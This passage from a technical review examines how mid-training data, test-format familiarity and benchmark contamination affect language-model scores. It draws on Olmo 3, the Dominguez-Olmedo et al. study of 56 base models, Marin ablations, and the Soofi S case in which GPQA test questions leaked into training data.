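| Mathematics | 19.2% | All of Dolmino's mathematics (10.7%), rewritten web pages, new problems modelled on MATH |
| Questions and answers | 13.9% | Synthetic questions based on Reddit, Wikipedia and other web pages |
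| Reasoning traces | 8.3% | Long solutions by other models, with their checks and corrections |
| Other instruction-like data | 6.1% | FLAN, and fine-tuning data from an earlier Ai2 project |
| Academic PDFs | 5.0% | High-quality papers and similar documents |

Ettinger and colleagues kept all question-and-answer data out of pretraining, partly because its "outsized impact on evaluation results" could have hidden the effects of other data sources in their experiments.

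They also improved the trial anneals. A standard trial now mixed 5 billion tokens from the candidate source with 5 billion tokens of web text, and they compared it with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. In OLMo 2, the only comparison had been with the checkpoint before the anneal, so the effect of the decay was part of every result. For mathematics they went on reporting gains over that checkpoint, after more than 80 trials covering 25 sources. These are the results for the main sources they kept:

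| Source | Origin | Gain on MATH | Gain on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolmino mathematics | Mostly problems in the style of GSM8K | 10.4 | 38.2 |
| TinyMATH | 100 new problems for each MATH training problem | 13.2 | 13.9 |
| CraneMath | Mathematical web pages, rewritten by a language model | 18.5 | 27.4 |
| MegaMatt | Another collection of rewritten mathematical web pages | 8.0 | 13.0 |

Dolmino's math data imitates GSM8K, and it raised the GSM8K score nearly four times as much as the MATH score. CraneMath starts from ordinary web pages and imitates neither test, yet it brought the largest gain on MATH and the second largest on GSM8K. That is better evidence that a model learned mathematics than anything in the OLMo 2 trials, although a model also learns from clearly written solutions how to lay out an answer.

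### Trade-offs between domains

A mixture has a fixed number of tokens, so adding more of one kind of text leaves less room for others. To measure this tradeoff, Ettinger and colleagues trained on two lopsided mixtures for 100 billion tokens each. One contained web text, questions and instructions but no mathematics, code or reasoning traces. The other had more mathematics, code and reasoning traces but no questions or instructions.

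| Mixture | Science questions, multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Free answers | Mathematics | Code | Filling gaps in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and instructions | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 | 37.7 |
| Final mixture | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 | 31.7 |

Leaving out mathematics, code and reasoning data did more harm than leaving out questions and instructions. The first omission lowered mathematics scores by about 30 points and brought almost no gain, since the final mixture did equally well on question answering. The second lowered scores by 4 to 8 points on the tests that use questions and instructions, but raised mathematics by 3.5 points and code by 4.4. A moderate amount of each kind of data seems to bring most of its benefit, as the small OLMo 2 trials also suggested.

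Adding individual sources also raised some scores and lowered others. Multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 compared with the web-only run, but lowered MATH from 6.1 to 4.5. Two new sets of reasoning traces raised GSM8K from 18.4 to 26.8 and HumanEval from 7.9 to 19.5, but lowered MMLU by 1.5 points. In a full-length test of an intermediate mixture, however, reasoning traces and instructions together improved scores on every group of tests. The average rose from 48.8 to 50.7 and mathematics from 43.1 to 48.7, with the total number of tokens unchanged.

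One trial shows that a benchmark score can misrepresent a model's ability. Chat models use reserved tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. When Ettinger and colleagues left these tokens in the instruction data, the model scored 0% on GSM8K, compared with 49.4% without them. The model had learned to include the tokens in its answers, which prevented the grading script from finding the result. With the same template written in ordinary text, the model scored 46.0%.

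### Decontamination and the final gains

Before the last of five rounds of full-length tests, Ettinger and colleagues searched the mid-training data for benchmark questions. Their program, decon, samples short runs of words at regular intervals in each document and looks them up in an index of the benchmarks. When it finds a match, it searches in both directions and removes the document if enough of the neighbouring text also matches. It compares questions, answers and reading passages separately because an early version missed short questions about long passages. They removed the benchmarks' training questions as well as the test questions, since some of their evaluations use both, and found whole test or validation sets inside public datasets such as FLAN. Removing the matches lowered scores on some benchmarks, including DROP and MATH, but not on GSM8K.

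| Test group | 7B before | 7B after mid-training | 7B after long-document stage | 32B before | 32B after mid-training | 32B after long-document stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.5 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 48.4 | 69.7 | 61.4 |
| Code | 19.8 | 31.9 | 30.6 | 29.8 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| Science questions, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 72.3 | 75.6 | 74.3 |
| Other multiple choice | 71.9 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 80.6 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
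| Free answers | 68.5 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 76.1 | 79.4 | 79.7 |

Mathematics scores rose by 36 points at 7B and 21 at 32B, and code scores by 12 and 10. The code gain is substantial, unlike in OLMo 2, as expected from a mixture with 20% code. In the next stage, which prepares the models for long documents, the 32B model lost 8.3 points of its mathematics gain and the 7B model lost 5.4, even though two-thirds of the text in that stage came from the mid-training mixture. The LLM-jp-4 run showed a similar decline, so some of the jump may depend on how recently a model was trained on mathematics.

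Olmo 3 also has four held-out tests, but the main results give only the finished models' scores on them. From OLMo 2 7B to Olmo 3 7B, scores rose by 13.0 points on the mathematics group and 7.5 on a held-out mathematics test. For code, they rose by 20.3 points on the group and 14.0 on the held-out test. The gains on these held-out tests, which the developers hadn't looked at, were therefore more than half as large as the gains on the groups, although the new pretraining data must account for some of the improvement.

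### Steerling-8B: the same method on a different kind of model

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) used the OLMo 2 approach to fix weaknesses in Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that learns to restore masked words instead of predicting the next one. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the model was poor at mathematics and code, and its MMLU score had been falling since the middle of pretraining. Madsen and colleagues tried four mixtures of 10 billion tokens each. All but the code-only mixture were about half web text. The balanced mixture followed Dolmino, with 21% mathematics, and the code-augmented mixture added 10% code to it.

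| Mixture | MMLU | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | HumanEval | MBPP | WinoGrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 29.8 | 14.0 | 48.4 | 67.3 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 59.6 | 32.1 |
| Half mathematics | 37.6 | 44.1 | 49.2 | 68.1 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 61.6 | 37.9 |
| Balanced | 41.6 | 32.8 | 49.7 | 69.3 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 61.6 | 37.1 |
| Code-augmented | 41.6 | 32.8 | 49.8 | 69.3 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 62.8 | 37.6 |
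| Code only | 30.3 | 8.6 | 43.4 | 63.0 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 58.3 | 30.1 |

Madsen and colleagues chose the code-augmented mixture because it was the only one to improve every benchmark, although the mathematics-heavy one had a slightly better average. The evidence for this distinction is weak. On HumanEval, the gain from 4.9% to 5.5% is one additional problem, and the two mixtures that got worse lost two problems. The balanced and code-augmented runs also have identical scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, to a tenth of a point. This would be very unlikely for two separately trained models, and may be a copying error.

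The rise on MMLU also depended on the masking schedule. Late in pretraining, Steerling had trained with most of each text masked. Madsen and colleagues suspected that this had damaged its knowledge, so they tried two masking schedules on the code-augmented mixture. With heavy masking, MMLU ended at 28.0%, below its starting point, while with evenly varied masking it reached 41.6%. The code-only run, which presumably used evenly varied masking, gained almost nothing, so the recovery seems to have needed both the mixture and the change in masking. GSM8K improved under either schedule.

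Madsen and colleagues say they kept the code-augmented recipe for the full run of 150 billion tokens, but mathematics fell from about 20% to 10.7% of the mixture, while code rose from about 10% to 20.5%. None of the four trials had tested that combination.

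## Fifty-six base models: how much of the gain is familiarity with the test format

The OLMo 2 trials suggested that much of the GSM8K jump came from practice with the task rather than from learning new mathematics. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) looked for the same effect in 56 base models from many developers, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

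Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define test-task training broadly, as any use of knowledge about the tests during training, short of including the test questions. Adding instruction-like data to pretraining counts, and so does choosing a data mixture by its benchmark scores, as Databricks and Ai2 did. They don't regard this as cheating, but they worry that a model with more of this training will look more capable than an otherwise equal model with less.

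They grouped the models by date and not by whether they had a mid-training stage, so their results measure how far newer models are ahead of older ones, and how much of that lead remains once every model has had the same practice. The results don't measure a jump within a single run.

### The gap at equal compute

Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo added instruction data to pretraining, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their text to resemble question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 through extensive benchmark trials. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore divided the models at November 2023. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 did not change their conclusions.

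Training compute also has to be taken into account, because models with more of it score higher. They estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and fitted the equation

A = α·max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

to the scores on each benchmark.

- A is the model's accuracy and C its training compute.
- r is the score from random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU.
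- c_e is the logarithm of the compute at which scores take off. Below this point the first term is zero, so an older model only guesses.
- α is the slope after take-off, or how much accuracy rises with each further step in log C.
- N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute.

Suppose MMLU scores start to rise above chance (25%) at 10²² FLOP and gain 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute. An older model trained with 10²³ FLOP would then score 40%. If θ is 0.07, a newer model with the same compute would score 47%, and the older model would have needed about three times as much compute to match it (10^(0.07/0.15) ≈ 2.9).

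The newer models' fitted lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, and the equation explained more than 90% of the variation in scores. The equation assumes the same lead for every newer model and the same take-off point for both groups, so it can't represent practice that lets smaller models take off.

### The same practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all 56 models on additional practice questions before testing them again. They did this because retraining the models on the same data would have been far too expensive, and the original data are mostly secret. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions (200 million tokens). Each model went through the data three times.

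Older models gained much more from this than newer ones, and many that had been guessing improved by more than 10 points. Afterwards there was no significant difference between the groups on either test. A further analysis splits the original lead into a part that runs through test-task training and a part that doesn't, with standard errors:

| Percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of newer models at equal compute | 7.3 | 19.1 |
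| Part due to test-task training | 7.1 ± 1.8 | 16.8 ± 3.2 |
| Part due to anything else | −0.4 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 3.2 |

(The parts don't add up exactly, because this analysis models the effect of compute with a slightly different curve.)

The split assumes that fine-tuning brings every model to the same level of practice. That holds only if the benefit of practice runs out, because otherwise models that started with more practice would still be ahead. The older models caught up, which suggests that the fine-tuning was long enough.

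The result is much more precise for MMLU than for GSM8K. On MMLU, any remaining lead is probably below 1.5 points. On GSM8K, the standard error is 3.2 points, so a remaining lead of 6 points, about a third of the original gap, would also fit the data.

Fine-tuning may also have held some newer models back. At the standard learning rate, it lowered the accuracy of Qwen2, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and two OLMo models, all in the newer group, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a lower rate for them. To test for a wider problem, they searched for the best learning rate for each newer model while leaving the older ones at the standard rate. On MMLU, the difference between the groups moved only from −0.5 to +0.5 points. They report no such search for GSM8K.

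The adjustment shifted a model's rank on GSM8K by 7.7 places on average, and in one case by 21. EleutherAI's Pythia models had scored at chance on both tests and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models had looked far superior, but after fine-tuning both families followed nearly the same trend. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also compared the best score at each level of compute before and after November 2023. The adjustment reduced the improvement between the two periods to one-sixth of its original size.

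Newer models still brought some progress. Many of them are small models trained on very many tokens, which usually gives a lower score than a larger model would reach with the same training compute. Yet Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute to train, and it takes much less compute to run.

### Recreating the gap and removing it

If practice explains the newer models' lead, giving the same practice only to older models should produce a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took the larger of the older models and fine-tuned a copy of each on the task data once. The copies outperformed the originals by slightly more than newer models outperform older ones, as expected if some newer models had no such practice. The difference disappeared after further fine-tuning of both the copies and the originals.

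They also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones by their compute and score. It was right 73.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.6% on MMLU. After the older models were trained on 64,000 practice examples, its accuracy fell to 52.5% on GSM8K and 52.2% on MMLU, both close to chance.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that newer models' lead depended on the question format. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which are usually tested in cloze format, newer models had no significant lead at equal compute. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked for a letter, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. That lead disappeared after every model was trained on the MMLU fine-tuning questions, which come from other benchmarks. Newer models also had no significant lead on MMLU when it was tested in cloze format, before any fine-tuning.

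Leaked test questions can't easily explain this pattern. A model that had memorised the answers to ARC should do better in both formats, but the lead appeared in only one. Newer models also led on GPQA and MuSR until all models had the same practice, even though neither test was likely to be in the training data, since access to GPQA's questions is restricted and MuSR was very new. But this evidence covers only models up to mid-2024, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) claims that test sets have since entered the training data of base models.

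### Practice moves the take-off point

Researchers call an ability emergent if models score near chance up to a certain scale and then improve quickly. MMLU performance is a standard example. Among the older models, scores began to rise above chance at about 10²² FLOP, the compute used to train Pythia 6.9B. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the same models repeatedly during fine-tuning and found that this threshold fell steadily. After fine-tuning on 64,000 questions, it was about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a seventeenth of the original threshold and the compute used to train Pythia 410M.

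After fine-tuning, the scores also fit a straight line in log C more closely. Before it, the line explained 63% of the variation in MMLU accuracy, because the flat stretch at chance doesn't fit a line. After fine-tuning on 64,000 questions, it explained 95%. The fit improved similarly on GSM8K.

The flat stretch before the sudden rise on MMLU seems to come mostly from the lettered format, and less from how the answers are counted. A well-known alternative explanation is that accuracy hides gradual progress, because it counts each answer only as right or wrong. If so, the sudden rise should disappear with a measure such as the Brier score, which uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. On MMLU it did not, and cloze prompts gave smooth curves even with accuracy as the measure.

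This fits the earlier guess that the Databricks model and OLMo 2 1B were still learning to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. Both had been trained with only about 2 to 4 × 10²² FLOP before the late data was added, not far past the point where MMLU scores usually start to rise. If the new data lowered that threshold, we would expect a large rise on MMLU within a few billion tokens, even if the models' knowledge barely changed.

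Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found a related effect within a single training run. They borrow the term "task demands" from developmental psychology, where it means difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure. A child may understand a concept but fail a test because the question is confusing. Similarly, a language model may assign a high probability to the right next word in a passage but do badly when the prompt asks which word is most likely to come next.

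They tested ten checkpoints of the first OLMo 7B model on easier and more demanding versions of the same task. For word prediction, they either measured the probability the model gave to the final word or asked the model for a prediction. The measured probability soon levelled off at a high value, while the score from asking kept rising for much longer. For puzzles about digit patterns, the model either had to write the answer or only had to give it a higher probability than the alternatives, which is essentially the cloze format. Here too, the ability appeared earlier in training on the easier version.

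In the word task, the model's underlying predictions had been good long before its score on the demanding version improved, so someone who followed only that version might conclude that the model had just acquired the ability. Across 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the gap between the two versions also tended to shrink with size, although the trend was not statistically significant for one of the four tasks and mostly didn't hold in the Pythia family. Hu and Frank didn't change the training data, however, so their results show that a format can hide an ability but not that mid-training reveals it.

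### What the equal scores show on MMLU and on GSM8K

Equal scores after the same fine-tuning show that practice can make up the difference between two models, but not what the practice taught. If one student has taken an algebra course and another hasn't, they may get the same marks once both have taken it, but that wouldn't mean the course only taught exam technique. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' definition of test-task training covers both possibilities, because it includes training on worked problems whether that teaches arithmetic or the test format.

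The lead on MMLU was probably mostly about format. The fine-tuning data contain only 30 million tokens, very little text for teaching facts from 57 subjects. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that this data is mostly about reading comprehension, whereas MMLU tests general knowledge. The cloze result is stronger evidence because switching to that format removed the lead without any training. However, cloze scores may differ less between good and bad models, which would also make a real difference in knowledge look smaller. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues allow for differences in range when they compare harder benchmarks, but they don't report this for cloze MMLU.

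GSM8K has no answer options to remove, so it has no equivalent of the cloze test, and the evidence comes only from fine-tuning. Each model was fine-tuned on 200 million tokens of mathematics, which it saw three times. In the OLMo 2 trials, about the same amount of mathematical text raised GSM8K scores by 35 points in a single pass, and arithmetic exercises greatly reduced calculation errors. The older models may therefore have learned some of the skills that newer ones had already learned in pretraining. The experiment shows that a modest amount of similar data can make up for the newer models' advantage on GSM8K, but the newer models may still have been better at mathematics before the fine-tuning.

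The adjustment for reasoning tests also depends on which data the evaluators choose. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* warns that fine-tuning one base model on different reasoning datasets can give very different scores, which makes comparisons between models unstable. It proposes reinforcement learning at test time as an alternative that needs no training set.

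Results on harder tests also suggest that practice doesn't explain the whole gain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned models on five newer benchmarks without adapting the fine-tuning data to them. To make the tests comparable, the second column gives the lead as a share of the gap between the best and worst models.

| Benchmark | Lead of newer models, relative to the range | Change after fine-tuning | Remaining lead significant? |
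|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15.3% | Disappears | No |
| GSM8K | 25.0% | Disappears | No |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 14.5% | Disappears | No |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 12.1% | Disappears | No |
| BBH (reasoning) | 9.7% | Falls by 40% | No |
| MATH, hardest level | 10.0% | Falls by 33% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | 13.7% | Falls by 19% | Yes |

On the hardest MATH problems, two-thirds of the lead remained after fine-tuning on 200 million tokens of mathematics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that a mismatch in format is the reason, because MATH contains many more typeset formulas than their fine-tuning data. They tested a similar idea on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten options. Most of the practice questions had four, so the models had hardly practised answering with letters after D. When the researchers cut every question to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points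 and was no longer statistically significant.

That supports the format explanation, but two-thirds of the remaining lead persisted. A real improvement in knowledge or mathematics would produce much the same pattern, because fine-tuning could close the gap on simple word problems, where a little training helps a lot, but leave it open on harder ones. Telling the explanations apart would require fine-tuning on data that matches the form of MATH exactly but contains only easy problems. If the lead on the hardest level then disappeared, it would have come mostly from familiarity with the format.

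(In a separate test of 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, newer ones also led until all had the same practice, though by less than among base models. Ordinary post-training evidently doesn't remove the difference by itself.)

### Rewriting science text as questions and answers

Finished models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of the training data's form. Marin, an open project for training language models, varied the form directly. *Different Data Ablations on Cooldown Annealing* describes a set of runs that started from the same checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model and lowered the learning rate, in most cases across 50 billion tokens.

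The control run used only filtered web text. In other runs, the Marin researchers replaced 30% of it with web pages that a classifier had selected as relevant to the science subjects in MMLU. They used these pages in their original form, rewritten as questions and answers, or half in each form. Other runs included 15% FLAN.

The two mixtures with rewritten pages did best on the science part of MMLU, about 2 points above the control. Rewriting also seemed to reduce the amount of data needed. A 50-billion-token run with 15 billion tokens of rewritten material performed about as well as a 100-billion-token run with 40 billion tokens of selected pages in their original form. The runs differ in length and proportions, so we can't tell from them precisely how much data rewriting saves.

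The rewritten pages cover the same topics as the originals, so their advantage suggests that the form of the text matters. But the model may have learned more than the format, because a question with a clear answer may also teach the fact itself better, and the language model that rewrote the pages may have added explanations.

Mixtures with FLAN did worse on average than those without it. This is a reason to doubt that format alone explains the gain, because FLAN should have helped if the model only needed more practice at answering questions. In the OLMo 2 trials, too, adding FLAN to better web text raised MMLU scores no more than adding code and reference works did. Both models had already trained for a long time and probably knew how to answer multiple-choice questions by letter. At that point, questions about the right subject seem to help more than questions in general.

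The gains in these experiments are small. If science makes up a fifth of MMLU, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The Marin researchers also ran each mixture only once, so a lead of 2 points could be partly noise. Even if the whole lead is real, it is far smaller than OLMo 2 1B's 17-point rise.

### A jump measured with two different prompts

The developers of OrbitLM, a small model that runs each text through the same layers several times, report a GSM8K jump of 48 points in *Closing the Loop*. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 35.3% after 210 billion tokens of pretraining and 83.3% after another 100 billion tokens of mid-training, mostly on instructions with responses. But the prompt changed too:

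| Model | GSM8K | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 35.3% | Five solved examples, plain text |
| After pretraining and a short reinforcement-learning run | 47.3% | Five solved examples, plain text |
| After pretraining and mid-training | 83.3% | No examples, chat format |

The developers note that the two models were given different prompts. Each prompt suits the model it was used on, so this is a reasonable comparison of the two models at their best, but it can't show how much better the model became at mathematics. Measuring that would require at least the mid-trained model's score on the five-example prompt, and preferably the pretrained model's score in the chat format too. Formatting details can matter a lot, as when an Olmo 3 trial scored 0% because of stray chat markers.

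The MMLU results are easier to interpret because the prompt had five examples both before and after mid-training. The score rose about 9 points, from 47.6%. A model at that level can already use the answer letters to some extent, so this gain is less likely to be a simple take-off effect, although the mid-training data contained a lot of FLAN.

The reinforcement-learning run in the middle row gives a partial estimate of what the pretrained model could already do. In this kind of training, the model tries each problem several times and becomes more likely to repeat what worked, without seeing solutions written by others. After 140 updates, the model had gained 12 points with the prompt unchanged, while its MMLU and HellaSwag scores had changed by half a point or less. The pretrained model may therefore already have been capable of at least a quarter of the 48 points, regardless of the prompt's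 effect.

The effect was much bigger in a larger run, which had about 1.3 trillion tokens of pretraining before a stage for longer texts. Reinforcement learning on MATH problems raised the score on a 500-problem sample of MATH from 25.8% to 74.6%, again in 140 updates and with the same prompt. GSM8K rose from 36.4% to 79.4%, although the model hadn't practised on it. The model's responses also grew from about 330 to 2,000 tokens, so part of what it learned was to write longer solutions. The model gained 43 points on GSM8K without any new worked solutions to imitate, which is hard to explain unless it already had most of the ability.

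This doesn't show that mid-training works the same way. Reinforcement learning can also improve skills, for example by reducing calculation errors, and the two runs used different kinds and amounts of data. But a base model's score of 35% on GSM8K is a poor measure of what it can do after a little training.

### Do estimates of data quality adjust for familiarity?

Test-task training also affects estimates of how much better training data has become. According to an estimate from September 2026, improvements in public pretraining data between 2019 and 2025 cut the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score by a factor of 12. The corresponding factor for better architectures and training methods is 3.7. The researchers trained small models (at most 10¹⁹ FLOP) with combinations of data and methods from different years, and compared them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

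The estimate does not adjust for task familiarity, because the researchers did not give the models the same task practice before testing them. But familiarity with lettered options is unlikely to be the main problem. Even after 64,000 practice questions, MMLU scores began to climb only at 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 60 times the compute of the largest models in the experiment. Models this small would mostly guess if they had to choose a letter, so the measured gains probably come from cloze-style scoring, where Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found no significant lead for newer models.

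Familiarity in a wider sense may well matter. Some developers select web pages that resemble instruction data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite DCLM-Baseline, a leading web corpus whose makers modeled their filter on a popular post-training dataset. They suggest that such corpora may do well largely because they contain more text that resembles the tests. The 2025 corpus in the estimate was filtered in a similar way, with a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model's performance.

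A corpus can look poor because it offers little preparation for a particular set of tests. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, may be an example. In the September 2026 experiment it did much worse than the older and far smaller OpenWebText, and the researchers think its contents are of little use for tests based on ordinary English prose. The Pythia models, which also trained on the Pile, scored at chance on MMLU and GSM8K until fine-tuning brought them into line with Qwen 1.5.

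It is unknown how much of the factor of 12 would remain after an adjustment. The sixfold reduction that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found can't be applied directly, since it comes from different tests, larger models and a much shorter period. But repeating the experiment at this scale would take fairly little compute. The researchers could fine-tune every small model on the same questions and recalculate the factor. The difference between the two figures would show how much of the improvement was preparation for the tests.

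## Test questions in the late-stage data: a disclosed case and ways to measure the effect

Practice questions contaminate the training data if they include test questions, and developers can include them without noticing. This happened with Soofi S, an open German and English model from a consortium with German government funding. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) explains how paraphrased test questions got into the model's annealing data.

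Soofi S has 31.6 billion parameters and uses about 3.2 billion of them for each token. Droste and colleagues pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens, nearly all at a constant learning rate. They then switched to a more selective mixture, lowered the rate to 1% of its peak over 5 trillion tokens, and continued at that low rate for another 1.6 trillion. The new mixture contained QA-base, a collection of paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks in English and German. QA-base had about 3.3 billion tokens, or 0.05% of the mixture.

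### A test set with the label "train"

Shortly after the release, outsiders looking through QA-base found paraphrased questions from GPQA, the test of difficult science questions. GPQA has no training questions, but its entire test set is a single file that the hosting platform Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The script that built QA-base selected data by that label, so it included the whole test. The paraphrases covered GPQA-Diamond, a widely used subset of 198 questions, in English and in machine-translated German.

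Droste and colleagues confirmed the finding, checked the other sources in QA-base and found that the same error had let in three more tests: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), BLiMP (grammar) and the Inverse Scaling tasks (on which larger models tend to do worse). They had not evaluated Soofi S on any of the three.

During annealing, the model's GPQA-Diamond score rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of 22 questions. Droste and colleagues had watched the scores during training and noticed nothing unusual, because GPQA-Diamond improved gradually and other tests improved too. HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and the science part of MMLU by 9.0. But the leak could hardly have caused a sudden rise, because they had shuffled all sources evenly through the stage, so the leaked questions appeared a few at a time over trillions of tokens.

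Nobody knows how much of the 11 points is inflation. Droste and colleagues removed the GPQA results from their report and recalculated every model's average without them, which left the other rankings unchanged. They also withdrew a group of held-out tests that had included GPQA, and published a corrected QA-base. But the corrections they list don't include retraining the model, and they give no score for a version without the leaked questions. Two shorter anneals from the checkpoint at 20 trillion tokens, one with the GPQA paraphrases and one without, would measure the inflation directly.

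### Data seeded from benchmarks

QA-base was meant to be test-task training. Droste and colleagues compare it to TinyMATH and the FLAN data in Olmo 3's mid-training mixture, and to the synthetic data that Nvidia generated from benchmark questions for Nemotron 3. Such data are closer to the test than ordinary instruction-like data because each new text is based on a real benchmark question. This is still practice if the question comes from the training set, but it is contamination if the question comes from the test set, even when the new text repeats none of the original sentences.

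The boundary therefore depends on knowing which questions belong to the test, and labels don't reliably show this. In *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, an account of how the Marin project prepares its data, Held (2026) warns that a file labelled "train" may contain another benchmark's test set.

Correct labels may not be enough either, because benchmark questions are not independent. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found near-duplicate questions in all the common benchmarks they examined. They also found questions whose text contained the answer to another question, for example because both came from the same document. If one question of such a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a paraphrase of the training question can reveal a test answer. Generating many variants of each training question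 also raises the chance that one will closely resemble a test question.

### Why the late stage is exposed

Web pretraining text also contains test questions, but a leak in mid-training data is more serious for three reasons. The curated sources are small, so developers often repeat them. Many of these sources come from benchmarks, directly or through several earlier datasets, and the Olmo 3 team found whole test sets inside public collections. Language models have also rewritten much of the material, so a search for a test question's exact wording can miss it.

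The model also has little time left to forget what it has seen. Bordt and colleagues measured forgetting by adding test questions to the training data of small models. They used questions from seven benchmarks, mostly on common sense and general knowledge, and scored them in cloze format. They kept another 10,000 questions out of the data for comparison. The models in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, with the added questions spread at random through the run.

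| Parameters | Questions not in the data | Questions seen 4 times | Questions seen 12 times | Questions seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies raised the larger models' scores by 15 points. In trial runs with a single copy, the difference was often only 1 or 2 points.

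To see how long the effect lasts, Bordt and colleagues added the questions to a 124-million-parameter model's data only between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, then continued with clean text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model still scored higher on the leaked questions. After 12.5 billion, the advantage was gone, even for questions that had appeared 144 times. In a variant where the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of new text, it never completely forgot the questions. Mid-training that repeats a small collection may therefore preserve a leak for longer than training on the same number of fresh tokens.

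They repeated the test on a partly trained checkpoint of the first OLMo 7B model, adding the questions from four benchmarks to its training data four times each. Scores rose by an average of 17 points. After 25,000 further updates on clean data, 13% of the remaining run, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Scores on two of the benchmarks returned to their original level, and about 2 points of the gain remained on the other two. By comparison, a whole OLMo 2 7B mid-training run takes only about 12,000 updates, and its learning rate falls to zero.

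The learning rate matters because part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, which shrinks the existing weights at every update in proportion to the learning rate. Bordt and colleagues found that models forget faster than weight decay alone predicts, so weight decay gives a rough upper limit on how much remains. If Soofi S used a weight decay of 0.1, a common value, an update's contribution to the weights would have halved every 6,900 updates at the peak learning rate and every 690,000 or so at the final rate. The final stretch had fewer than 63,000 updates, so weight decay would have removed only about 6% of what the model had learned just before it.

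A low learning rate also means that the model learns less from a leaked question, so a leak does not have the most effect in the last few updates of a run. In the experiments of Bordt and colleagues, questions whose copies were spread evenly through training showed the strongest overfitting, ahead of those with copies near the end. But if a question appears only once, its effect is more likely to last until the end of training when it appears late.

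### Searching for matching text

Developers who search for matching sequences of words or tokens (n-grams) either remove the matching documents before training or mark the affected questions afterwards. Held describes an exact search for 13-word sequences for Marin's latest large training run, after which every matching document was removed. Those documents contained 13.66 billion of the 25.25 trillion tokens, or about 0.05%.

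Exact search doesn't find paraphrases. Suppose a test question begins "A baker sells 12 loaves each morning and twice as many in the afternoon", and the training data has "Every morning a bakery sells a dozen loaves, then double that number after lunch". The problem is the same, but the sentences share no two consecutive words. A German translation leaves even less to match. The new safeguards for Soofi S include an n-gram search, which would probably have missed many of the GPQA paraphrases. They also include a list of permitted parts for each dataset, based on the benchmark's original publication, which is more likely to have worked.

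The search can also flag questions that gave the model no advantage. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, note that a phrase such as "a mosaic with chips of" can match a mathematics problem to an unrelated page. They compared four ways of scoring matches on 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families, whose training data they could search. The best method overall measured how much of a question its longest unbroken match covered, whereas adding up all the matches gives a high score to questions made of common phrases from many different pages. Matching runs of eight tokens worked better than matching longer ones, and ignoring text that occurred only once in the training data caused the search to miss real leaks.

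### Estimated performance gain

A match shows that text was in the training data, but not that it helped the model. Singh and colleagues therefore calculate the estimated performance gain:

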